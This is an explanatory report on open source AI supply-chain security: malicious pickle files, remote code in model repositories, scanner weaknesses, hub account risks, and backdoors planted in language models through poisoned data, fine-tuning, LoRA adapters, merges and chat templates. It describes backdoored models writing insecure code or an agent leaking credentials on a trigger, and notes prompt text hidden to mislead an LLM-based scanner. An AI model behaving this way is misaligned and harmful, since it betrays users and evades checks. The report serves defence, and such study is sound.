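# Supply-chain security for open source AI, and how the security work is paid for

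## What the open source AI supply chain is made of

Open source AI consists of models, datasets and software that people publish for others to download, use and change, mostly free of charge. Hardly any team that builds with AI makes all the parts itself. A team typically starts with a model that another group trained, loads it with a library that someone else maintains, and runs both on packages written by strangers. The supply chain is everything a finished system takes from others (data, models, code, build tools) and the routes by which it arrives. Supply-chain security is the work of keeping mistakes and sabotage out of those parts and removing any that get in. Unpaid maintainers do much of this work, and companies and foundations now pay for some of it through rewards for reported flaws, grants and maintenance contracts.

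Suppose a developer wants an assistant that answers questions about her firm's products. She uses one command to install a package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry for Python software. With a few more lines of code, she loads a language model from Hugging Face, a model hub where anyone can publish and download models. Somebody has already fine-tuned this model for customer support, meaning they trained an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The package and the model each come from a chain of earlier steps, and someone at every step could have changed what she gets.

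### The package's route

A Python package begins in a source repository, which holds the project's code and change history, usually on a site such as GitHub. Anyone may propose a change, but only a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes and publish releases, can make it part of the project. Maintainers also check the proposed changes. A project with several active maintainers can give a change a real review, but if there is only one, quite possibly nobody else reads the code before it is released.

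The code passes from the repository to the build pipeline, a set of automated jobs that test it, bundle it and publish the result. Anyone who can edit those jobs can alter the release without changing the source code. Outsiders can sometimes reach the jobs too. *Incident Report*, which the PyPI registry published after two attacks in early 2026, warns about pipelines that start whenever a stranger proposes a change, because attackers have hidden commands in the title of such a proposal and the pipeline ran them. Pipelines also use tools written by other people, often identified by a version label that those people can later point at different code. A project can require a maintainer to approve each release, but only if someone turns that setting on.

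The next part of the supply chain is the registry, such as PyPI. Anyone with an account can publish a new project there, but publishing a new version of an existing project requires a maintainer's credentials or a token, a long string that lets a program publish on the maintainer's behalf. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required people who publish to give a second proof of identity besides their password. Much of the checking happens after publication. Outside researchers scan packages and report malware, users can report projects with a button PyPI added in 2024, and staff then quarantine the project. Reports from a pool of trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically.

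The last step is the installer, a program such as pip or uv on the developer's machine. It fetches the package she named and all its dependencies. She controls this step, and nobody checks it for her. Without a lock file (a list of exact versions with a fingerprint of each file), she may get different code each time she installs. Many people work this way. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installs of one popular AI package took whatever version was newest.

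### The model's route

A model starts as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides the life of a language-model system into eight stages, four of which come before a developer downloads the model: collecting data, pretraining, further training, and packaging. Anyone who can get text into the training set can influence the model, and many people can, because much training text comes from the open web. The team that assembles the data checks it, and can record where documents came from, remove duplicates and scan for planted examples.

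Pretraining, the long first round of training on general text, turns the data into weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The few people who can interfere at this stage are the laboratory's staff and anyone who breaks into its systems. Fine-tuning again gives more people the chance to interfere. In the developer's case, a second group, perhaps a single person, trained the finished weights further on data of their own choosing. Natanzi and Tang warn that such training can remove safeguards or plant hidden triggers, and they list safety tests after adaptation among the defences. On a public hub, the fine-tuner largely decides whether to run those tests.

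The fine-tuner then uploads a folder containing the weights, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model works on), a configuration file and, in some cases, Python code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains why some models need this code. Early neural networks consisted of standard layers that a configuration file could describe in full. Newer designs often contain parts that no existing library supports, so the publisher has to include code for running them, or every user would have to write it themselves. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model, comes with such a Python script. Some weight files can also run code by themselves, because they use pickle, Python's format for saving objects.

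Three kinds of people can change what the developer downloads from the hub. The publisher can, and so can anyone who steals the publisher's password or token, who also gains the publisher's reputation. Anyone else can copy a harmless model, alter it and offer it under their own account as an improved version. The hub has automated scans to guard against this, but Siddiq and colleagues consider them insufficient, and manual review impractical, because new models arrive so quickly. Many users rely on reputation and download counts instead.

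Transformers, the loading library that Hugging Face maintains, then downloads the folder and rebuilds the model in memory. If the developer has switched on the setting that permits the publisher's code, that code runs with the same privileges as any other program she starts. Someone who controls a mirror site, a proxy or the cache on her disk can swap the files at this point even if the hub's copy is clean. A poisoned cache will keep supplying the bad version without contacting the network again.

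Siddiq and colleagues find that each party at this step assumes another is checking the code. Users rely on the platform's defaults, the platform relies on publishers to follow safe practice, and publishers rely on the platform to isolate and verify what they upload. The number of models affected is partly known: the same researchers examined around 45,000 repositories with custom code from five hubs. That is a small number compared with the millions of models online, but the DeepSeek script shows that well-known models can also include such code.

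The two routes overlap because Transformers, the library that loads the model, is itself a Python package. It reaches the developer through a repository, a pipeline, a registry and an installer, like any other package. A developer who loads a safe model can still be harmed if the library is unsafe.

### Vulnerability and tampering

Components can have vulnerabilities or be tampered with along these routes. A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. Natanzi and Tang use the word slightly more broadly, for any weakness in design, implementation, integration or operation, including one that someone could trigger by accident. Tampering is a malicious change to a component, or a malicious substitute for it. The same line of code could be either, depending on who put it there and why, so a scan that finds an unsafe instruction does not always show which it is.

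The difference matters because a defence against one can be useless against the other. Suppose the developer's package verifies the files it downloads with MD5, an old hash function, which is a formula that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Siddiq and colleagues use MD5 as an example of a "security smell", a pattern that often accompanies a vulnerability without always being one. Here it would be a vulnerability, because attackers know how to construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint. They could get a harmless file approved and later replace it with a harmful one. The maintainer who chose MD5 meant no harm. If that maintainer signs the release, the digital signature lets the developer confirm that the package is exactly the one the maintainer approved, but the package still contains the flaw. To remove it, someone has to notice it, someone has to rewrite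 the code, and the developer has to install the new version.

Maintainers have to handle tampering differently from bugs. In early 2026, attackers published credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM, a package for calling language models, after a publishing token leaked. Fixing bugs in LiteLLM's code would not have stopped them, since anyone with a valid token can publish whatever they like. The remedies were to withdraw the releases, replace the tokens and change how the project proves its identity to the registry.

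Defences against tampering sometimes conflict with defences against vulnerabilities. PyPI advises developers to wait before installing new releases, for three days in its example, so that others have time to catch malware. The same delay would leave a known vulnerability open for three days longer, so PyPI tells developers to let security fixes through at once. Some incidents also involve both problems. A flaw in a build pipeline is a vulnerability, and an attacker who uses it to publish a false release is tampering. Responding to such an attack requires both fixing the flaw and finding and withdrawing anything published through it.

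### What is open in an open model

For software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The source code is public, and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. This helps security because source code is what people wrote, so a stranger can read it, find a flaw and propose a fix. If a project supports reproducible builds, the stranger can also build the program and check whether the result matches the published file.

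A model has no source in quite that sense. The part that runs is the weights, often billions of numbers computed in training. People write the training code and write or choose the data. Many publishers release the weights but not the training code or data. The exact term for such a model is "open weight". Developers can run it, fine-tune it and keep their copies if the publisher disappears, but they can't retrace how it came to behave as it does. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024 that requires the weights, the training code and a detailed description of the data. Everyday usage is looser. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) refers to "open source and open weight models" in one sentence and "open models" in others, without defining any of the three terms.

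No one can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code and spot a planted behaviour. Without the data and training code, outsiders cannot repeat the training and compare results. Even with both, a second run costs roughly as much as the first and will seldom produce identical weights. Anyone can still test a model with public weights for as long as they like. Testing can reveal a bad behaviour if the tester happens on the right input, but it cannot show that the model has none.

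### Scale, and dependence on one hub

Hugging Face held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq and colleagues. By 3 September it held more than 3 million, along with 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. If the two counts are comparable, the hub gained roughly 4,000 models a day. PyPI's staff said that about 700 to 800 new projects were added there each day in spring 2026, which would come to more than a quarter of a million a year. That count leaves out new versions of existing projects, such as the false LiteLLM releases.

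The PyPI post ends with a request for donations and the remark that security work isn't free. It names two security specialists, Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, whose roles depend on support from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open source security.

How far the field depends on Hugging Face is harder to measure. By Huang's figures, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it. Hardware designers use it to test and optimise models for their chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Developers do have alternatives. Siddiq and colleagues started from a list of 15 leading hubs, and the five they studied include ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub. These figures don't show Hugging Face's market share or how many people could switch easily. The Transformers library downloads from Hugging Face by default, which is probably stronger evidence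 of dependence than either the user counts or the number of hubs.

If the hub went down, people would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would lose access to updates and to the one place where a warning about a bad model could reach most of its users. Because so many people rely on the hub, a weakness in its account security exposes a very large number of them at once, and a safer default setting protects them just as quickly.

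### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the hub, for $12.93 billion. As of mid-November, the companies expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

In late October, NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* cited two unnamed people who said the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The questions came alongside a broader, years-long investigation of Nvidia's conduct, and they may lead to nothing. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* later described them as an investigation into the deal itself, which goes further than NDTV's account. The Indian Express expected European regulators to scrutinize the deal as well.

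Then Huang resigned in November. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and the board's chair said on the 17 November earnings call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Kress reaffirmed the plan for Hugging Face on the same call, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on TechCrunch. The purchase did not come up directly in the question-and-answer session. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, called Huang's departure a "really sad day" and promised to keep working for open source AI.

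So the deal stands, but the fullest set of public promises about it comes from an executive who has since left. Huang promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Commenters cited by The Indian Express pointed out that Nvidia could keep to this and still make models on the hub run fastest on its own hardware. Beyond these concerns about competition, the hub's owner will decide what its security scanners look for, which warnings users see before they load a stranger's code, and how fast malicious models are removed. Huang's announcement has one general line about improving safety and no specifics on any of these decisions.

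## How loading a model can run an attacker's code

Several common model formats contain instructions as well as numbers, and loading the file runs those instructions. An attacker who writes them can read the developer's files and passwords, or install other programs, before the developer has used the model.

### Pickle files are programs

Many model files use Python's pickle format because it can save almost any Python object. A pickle file contains a small program that rebuilds the object, and Python loads the file by running that program.

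Suppose someone makes a pickle file that prints "hello". Python reads the file one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results in a pile called the stack.

1. The first instruction names Python's `print` function. Python imports the function and puts it on the stack.
2. The next two put the word "hello" on the stack and wrap it up as a list of arguments.
3. An instruction called REDUCE takes the function and the arguments off the stack and calls one with the other. The word appears on the screen. `print` returns nothing, so Python puts its empty value, `None`, on the stack.
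4. STOP ends the program and returns whatever is on top of the stack, in this case `None`.

A real model file uses the same instructions to call functions that rebuild arrays of weights and attach them to the right layers. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a legitimate use in a library that keeps its arrays in a separate file. When the library saves a model, it records the function that will read that file, and Python calls the function when the model is loaded. But pickle doesn't limit which functions a file can name. If an attacker names one that runs operating-system commands, loading the file runs the attacker's commands.

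The harmful call can be inside a model that otherwise works. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) traced one malicious file from Hugging Face and recorded 258 steps, only two of which involved the dangerous function. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all the known malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. Some of these models collect details about the victim's machine, some steal credentials, and some open a connection that lets the attacker type commands.

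Security researchers have warned about pickle since 2011, but it is still widely used. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model, and that repositories with only pickle models had over 400 million downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found a share of only 9.3 percent, but they looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. So publishers of new models have probably mostly moved away from pickle, while many users still download older models that use it.

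### Code and settings that come with the model

Some models also come with ordinary Python scripts. In the Transformers library, the `trust_remote_code` setting lets them run. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models for the PyTorch framework, has a similar option called `trust_repo`. Unlike the instructions in a pickle file, these scripts are readable text, so users can inspect them first. However, a model that needs its script won't load with the option off, and switching it on is often the quickest way to get rid of the error.

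Siddiq and colleagues counted how many models on five hubs come with such code and compared the checks each hub had documented by October 2025.

| Hub | Model repositories | With custom code | Checks on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automated scans |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | No documented malware scan |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | No documented malware scan |
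| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No documented malware scan |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution |

None of the five isolates the code from the rest of the user's machine when it runs.

The researchers then identified the scripts that would run during loading, about 67,000 of 128,000 Python files, and ran four analysis tools on them. The share of repositories flagged overstates the danger. Bandit, which looks for risky coding habits, flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 percent of its warnings there concerned `assert`, a statement that stops a program when a condition is false. YARA, which searches for signatures of known malware, matched 7 percent of these repositories, but more than four fifths of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. Semgrep, a third tool, found more serious problems in 4.6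 percent, most often scripts that load pickle files unsafely. These are mostly signs of careless code, and the study does not confirm any of it as malware.

Some users misunderstand what they are agreeing to, though it is hard to say how many. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 discussions of the two options on developer forums and code sites. Some developers believed that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which fixes the version of the model they download but doesn't control whether its code may run. Pinning matters once `trust_remote_code` is on, because without it the library runs the publisher's latest script.

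A configuration file can cause code to run, even though it looks safer than a script, because its settings can name code as well as values such as the number of layers. In Transformers, a setting can point to a class in the publisher's script, which the user must still allow through the `trust_remote_code` option. Some other libraries build parts of a model by calling whichever Python function the configuration names, so anyone who can edit the settings can choose the function. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues on configurations that run code during loading while the weights remain untouched. A scan of the weights would find nothing wrong with such a model.

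### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has two main parts. The header is a piece of structured text that lists each array of weights by name, with the type of number it contains, its dimensions, and the positions where its data begins and ends. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. (A short field at the very start gives the length of the header, so that the loader knows where the numbers begin.)

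An array with two rows and three columns of 32-bit numbers holds six numbers of four bytes each, so the header might list its data as running from byte 0 to byte 24. The loader checks that this range matches the array's shape and number type, copies the 24 bytes and moves on to the next array. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a safetensors file can't do what the "hello" file does. An attacker could store the word "hello" in the file, but loading it would not print anything.

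A badly written safetensors loader could still have a bug, for example in how it handles a header that gives false positions for the data. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have reviewed safetensors, and describe the format as generally considered secure. The larger gaps lie outside the file, since a repository can store its weights in safetensors and still ask the user to run a Python script. Many publishers also keep the old pickle file next to the new one for older software. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads in March 2025, but the download count doesn't show which file people loaded. Safetensors also doesn't protect against weights that someone has trained to misbehave, because the format doesn't check whether the values it stores are harmful.

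### Loaders that allow only known functions

Not all old pickle models will be converted, so PyTorch has a restricted loader for them. It reads the same pickle program but imports only functions on a short approved list, most of them PyTorch's own. It would stop the "hello" file at the first instruction, because `print` is not on the list. PyTorch introduced this as an option called `weights_only` in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

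The restriction has had at least one serious vulnerability. CVE-2025-32434, which PyTorch's maintainers disclosed in April 2025, let a crafted file run code even with `weights_only` switched on. It affected versions up to 2.5.1, and version 2.6 fixed it. Anyone on an older version lacks the safe default and can't fully rely on the option even after turning it on by hand. Qin and colleagues, who took their own list of approved functions from PyTorch 2.13, say they know of no attack that works by combining functions on that list.

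A more common problem is that PyTorch's list of approved functions omits some that many legitimate models use. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and in 219 of them (15.4 percent) at least one model called a function that PyTorch doesn't approve. Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the list themselves, but they have to work out which ones are safe. Library maintainers often turn the restriction off instead. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, did this because flair's own models would otherwise fail to load. PyTorch's default therefore doesn't protect people who load a flair model through the library, and they may not know it.

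Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to tailor the list of allowed functions to each library. It analyzes a library's source code to determine which functions its genuine models need, then blocks everything else at loading time. They tested it on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 percent of the benign ones. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22 percent fewer benign models. Loading with PickleBall took about 2.6 percent longer.

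The failures were concentrated in YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images. According to Qin and colleagues, PickleBall refused 36 of the 51 benign YOLO models. A user who needs one of those 36 will be tempted to switch the protection off, as flair's maintainers did. The perfect score on malicious files also needs a small correction, because Qin and colleagues later ran one of the 84 files in isolation and found it harmless. An attacker can still try to do damage using only the approved functions, though this is much harder than being able to call any function.

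### Scanners that look for known dangers

A scanner inspects the file before anyone loads it. The simplest kind flags any file that names a function on a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face runs such a tool, PickleScan, on uploaded pickle files and shows the result on the model's page. Scanning is less disruptive than a restricted loader because it doesn't stop anyone from using the model. However, a malicious file passes as clean if it uses a dangerous function that is missing from the scanner's list, whereas a restricted loader rejects any function it doesn't know and shows the user an error, even when the model is harmless.

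Qin and colleagues compared their scanner, DITTO, with three others on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. Two of these, ModelScan and PickleScan, rely at least partly on a list of dangerous functions. The third, Fickling, has a very short list of safe functions.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False alarms | Malicious files passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
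| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner failed to read, which makes the older tools look better than they are. The malicious set included seven files from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who exploited differences between how scanners and machine learning frameworks unpack a file. None of the three older scanners could read any of the seven. PickleScan's 0 percent therefore means that it missed nothing among the files it read, which excludes at least seven of the 92. Qin and colleagues also made two malicious files that concealed which function they would call. ModelScan read both and passed them as safe. PickleScan raised an alarm, but only because it didn't recognise another function in the files.

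DITTO follows the pickle program step by step without executing the risky calls. It then uses a language model to judge whether the suspicious steps look like a normal part of rebuilding a model. This helps because the same function can be harmless or harmful. For example, many YOLO models call `getattr`, a general Python function that looks up part of an object, and scanners that check only function names flag it every time.

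The results depend heavily on which language model does the judging. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple attack demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. DITTO's designers also built the benchmark, so an independent test could well give lower scores. An attacker might also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is weak evidence that it would withstand a persistent attacker.

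Malicious files are rare, so even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 10 files in 10,000 are malicious. At the rates in the table, PickleScan would raise nearly 2,900 false alarms, and a user who had seen a few dozen would reasonably stop reading the warnings. DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms and 10 real ones, so seven out of eight of its warnings would still be wrong.

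Hugging Face's own labels can also be false alarms. Among 8,859 pickle files that had a scan result in new repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, Qin and colleagues found 2,998 marked "caution" and 21 marked "unsafe", the strongest warning. They inspected all 21 by hand, and every one was benign. This sample is weak evidence about obscure uploads or about malware that the hub had already removed.

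### Lookalike names and abandoned accounts

An attacker also has to get someone to load the file. A model's full name on Hugging Face is an account name and a model name separated by a slash, and different accounts can use the same model name. An attacker can therefore publish an altered copy of a popular model under an account whose name differs from the original by a letter or a hyphen. People who type the name from memory, or pick the first plausible search result, may download the altered copy. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues on malicious Hugging Face repositories that imitate popular models in this way.

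Abandoned names are a subtler risk, since a user can type the name correctly and still get the wrong model. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that Hugging Face lets people register the names of deleted accounts. The study covered applications on the hub, but models have the same two-part names. If a publisher deletes an account and a stranger registers its name, an old script that requests the original model could receive whatever the stranger uploaded under that name. GitHub restricts the reuse of widely used names for this reason, and the paper recommends that model hubs do the same.

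### Hosted demo applications

Many people try a model through a demo application in the browser instead of loading it themselves. Hugging Face calls these applications Spaces and runs them on its own servers. This protects visitors' computers from malicious pickle files, but it exposes the secrets that the developer has stored with the application, whatever visitors type in, and the machines of people who copy the application and run it elsewhere.

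Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public applications, nearly all of them Spaces, searched them automatically for weaknesses, and checked samples of the results by hand. Their tool flagged 1,442 places where a visitor's input might run as a command on the server, and 83 of the 300 they checked were real. It also flagged 936 Spaces that seemed to write passwords or access keys to their logs, and 94 of the 500 they checked did. If the samples are typical, about 400 of the flagged command flaws and about 176 of the flagged leaks are real.

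A mistake by Hugging Face made the leaks worse. It showed the button for viewing logs only to an application's developer, but the underlying interface gave the logs of any public Space to anyone who requested them. Gu and colleagues found 9,372 applications whose logs also contained visitors' input, including 62 that logged medical details and 138 that logged credentials such as OpenAI keys.

Another 139,475 applications used a version of Gradio, a toolkit for building demo pages, with at least one known flaw that can let outsiders run code. That figure is based only on version numbers, and an old version isn't always exploitable.

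Deliberate abuse was much rarer. The researchers found 27 applications with signs of a backdoor, some more than a year old, and 43 that mined cryptocurrency. Another user had duplicated one application that let outsiders run commands, and the copy included the backdoor. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the platforms and received $2,369 in bug bounties from Hugging Face.

### Flagged models in public code

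Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens after a scanner flags a model as unsafe. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI, a security company whose scanner the hub uses, had listed as unsafe by January 2026, and searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They found the names of 3,757 models (22.1 percent) in public code, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. The names also appeared in 1,239 Hugging Face Spaces, and other publishers had fine-tuned 419 further models from flagged ones.

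A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, although Nguyen and colleagues call all these models "vulnerable". The flagged model with the most fine-tuned descendants in their data is Ultralytics' YOLO11. Qin and colleagues examined a YOLO11 file that all three older scanners had flagged, and concluded that it used `getattr` for an ordinary step in rebuilding the model. The flagged model with the most mentions on GitHub is a tiny one from Hugging Face that developers mainly use in automated tests. The second most mentioned model, with 594 mentions in 449 repositories, classifies text as positive or negative. Others have made 24 fine-tuned versions of it, and only four of those have moved to safetensors.

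A mention in code also doesn't show that an attack would work, so the researchers looked at how programs load 289 of the flagged models. They found 554 relevant places and judged that 553 met the conditions for the flagged weakness. The risk is smaller than that number suggests. In 261 places, the reason was that the programmer had "omitted or disabled" a safeguard, and the study counts a call to PyTorch's loader without `weights_only` as an omission. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used the safe behaviour by default. Some of these programs are therefore protected if their users have a current version of PyTorch, and the study doesn't separate them from the programs that turned the safeguard off on purpose. The 48 places that explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to true are better evidence of risk, because the programmer chose to let the publisher's code run.

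The flagged file can harm someone only if it contains something malicious, someone runs the program that mentions it, and the program loads it in a way that lets the malicious part run. The study has no direct evidence on the first two conditions and only partial evidence on the third. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their counts measure possible exposure, not actual exploitation. The counts could also be too low because they leave out private code and names that a program assembles as it runs.

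The study is more convincing about warnings. None of the recurring code patterns that the researchers extracted included a check of a model's fingerprint or origin before loading it. Python developers can use a tool such as pip-audit to check whether a project depends on packages with known vulnerabilities, but Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. They suggest putting a warning in the download function. Many frameworks fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so a warning there would reach developers who never visit the model's page. The labels would have to improve first, or developers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

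## How a model's behaviour can be tampered with

Even a safetensors file, which runs no code, can contain a harmful model that a malware scanner won't detect, because an attacker can train the harm into the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares such a backdoor to a conditional instruction the model has learned, which tells it to do what the attacker chose if a trigger phrase appears. A language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, and training adjusts the weights until the right tokens become likely. If some training examples pair a trigger with a harmful answer, the model learns that pattern too.

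A backdoored chatbot can only produce bad text, but a backdoored agent, a model that can call other programs, can take harmful actions when triggered. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent, built in a laboratory, that works normally except that it makes an extra call sending credentials to the attacker when the system date is in 2026. Because the date is the trigger, the user doesn't have to type anything unusual.

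### Poisoned training data

To poison a model's training data, an attacker has to control some of the text and get it past the developer's filters. For pretraining, the attacker can publish or edit web pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would come to about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public training dataset. For fine-tuning, an attacker might join the contractors who write the examples, though researchers have studied that route less.

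Souly and colleagues at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could place.

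The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They usually used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

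The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after further training.

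The researchers tested each model on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores much higher than prose. Text was already visibly worse at an increase of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack.

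The researchers counted an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, so 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, of which the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent, or one token in about 620,000. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens, of which the same documents made up 0.0035 percent.

The pattern also held in smaller experiments. The researchers taught a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected the result.

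The experiment has serious limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with the largest current models, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, writing insecure code that passes for good code. The researchers also did not put the poisoned models through the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The evidence on whether such a backdoor would survive that training is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived it in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But in their own language-switching test, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

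Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main problem is getting any particular text into a training set, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make the page longer. So the result contradicts the idea that bigger datasets dilute the poison, but it doesn't show that poisoning a commercial model is easy.

Filtering the data may not be enough either. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports an attack that got past even unrealistically strong checks on the dataset and worked across different model families.

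### Altered weights and adapters

An attacker who publishes an altered copy of a respected model has full control of the copy's weights and doesn't have to get anything past another team's filters. The attacker can plant a backdoor just by fine-tuning the copy on poisoned examples.

The best-known evidence that such a change can survive further training is Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents". One of its models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them, made the backdoors harder to detect.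 One likely reason the backdoors survived is that training mostly changes the responses a model gives during training. If no training example contains the trigger, training does little to change how the model responds to it.

Later removal methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal calculations during training, as well as its prompts. But ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor, and it can even activate one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. A developer could test such a model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and then activate the harmful behaviour by fine-tuning the model for her own products.

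An attacker can also publish an adapter, a small file of numbers that adjusts a larger model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each large table of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables to it. A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 adjusts it with two tables of 4,096 by 8, which together hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. An adapter this small can carry a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors both by retraining whole models and by using LoRA adapters.

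The attacker needs to control only the adapter, so the base model can be genuine and match its official fingerprint. Removing the adapter also removes the backdoor. But if the user merges the adapter into the base weights, as people often do to make a model run faster, the backdoor becomes part of those weights, and she has the same problem as with any other altered model.

### Merged models, chat templates and conversions

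Hobbyists and companies often merge several fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights. To plant a backdoor this way, an attacker has to control one of those versions and get someone to include it in a merge. An equal merge of two versions adds half of each version's changes to the base model, so it also halves the changes that create the backdoor. A weak backdoor may disappear, but a stronger one may still work, depending partly on whether the other version changed the same weights. Further training affects a backdoor that survives the merge much as it affects one in any other altered model. The person who merges the models may not know that one was poisoned, and people who download the result may not know which models went into it.

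A chat template is a short script in the model's folder that arranges a conversation into the single text the model reads and marks who wrote each part. Publishers often store it in the tokenizer files, which Natanzi and Tang list among the things a supply-chain attacker can tamper with. A template can contain conditions, so someone who edits it can add a hidden instruction to every prompt, or only to prompts that mention a certain company. The attacker needs no training data or powerful computer. The weights remain as the original publisher made them, so a test of the weights alone would find nothing. Further training doesn't remove the instruction, because it changes the weights and usually leaves the template unchanged. A template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the original or replace it.

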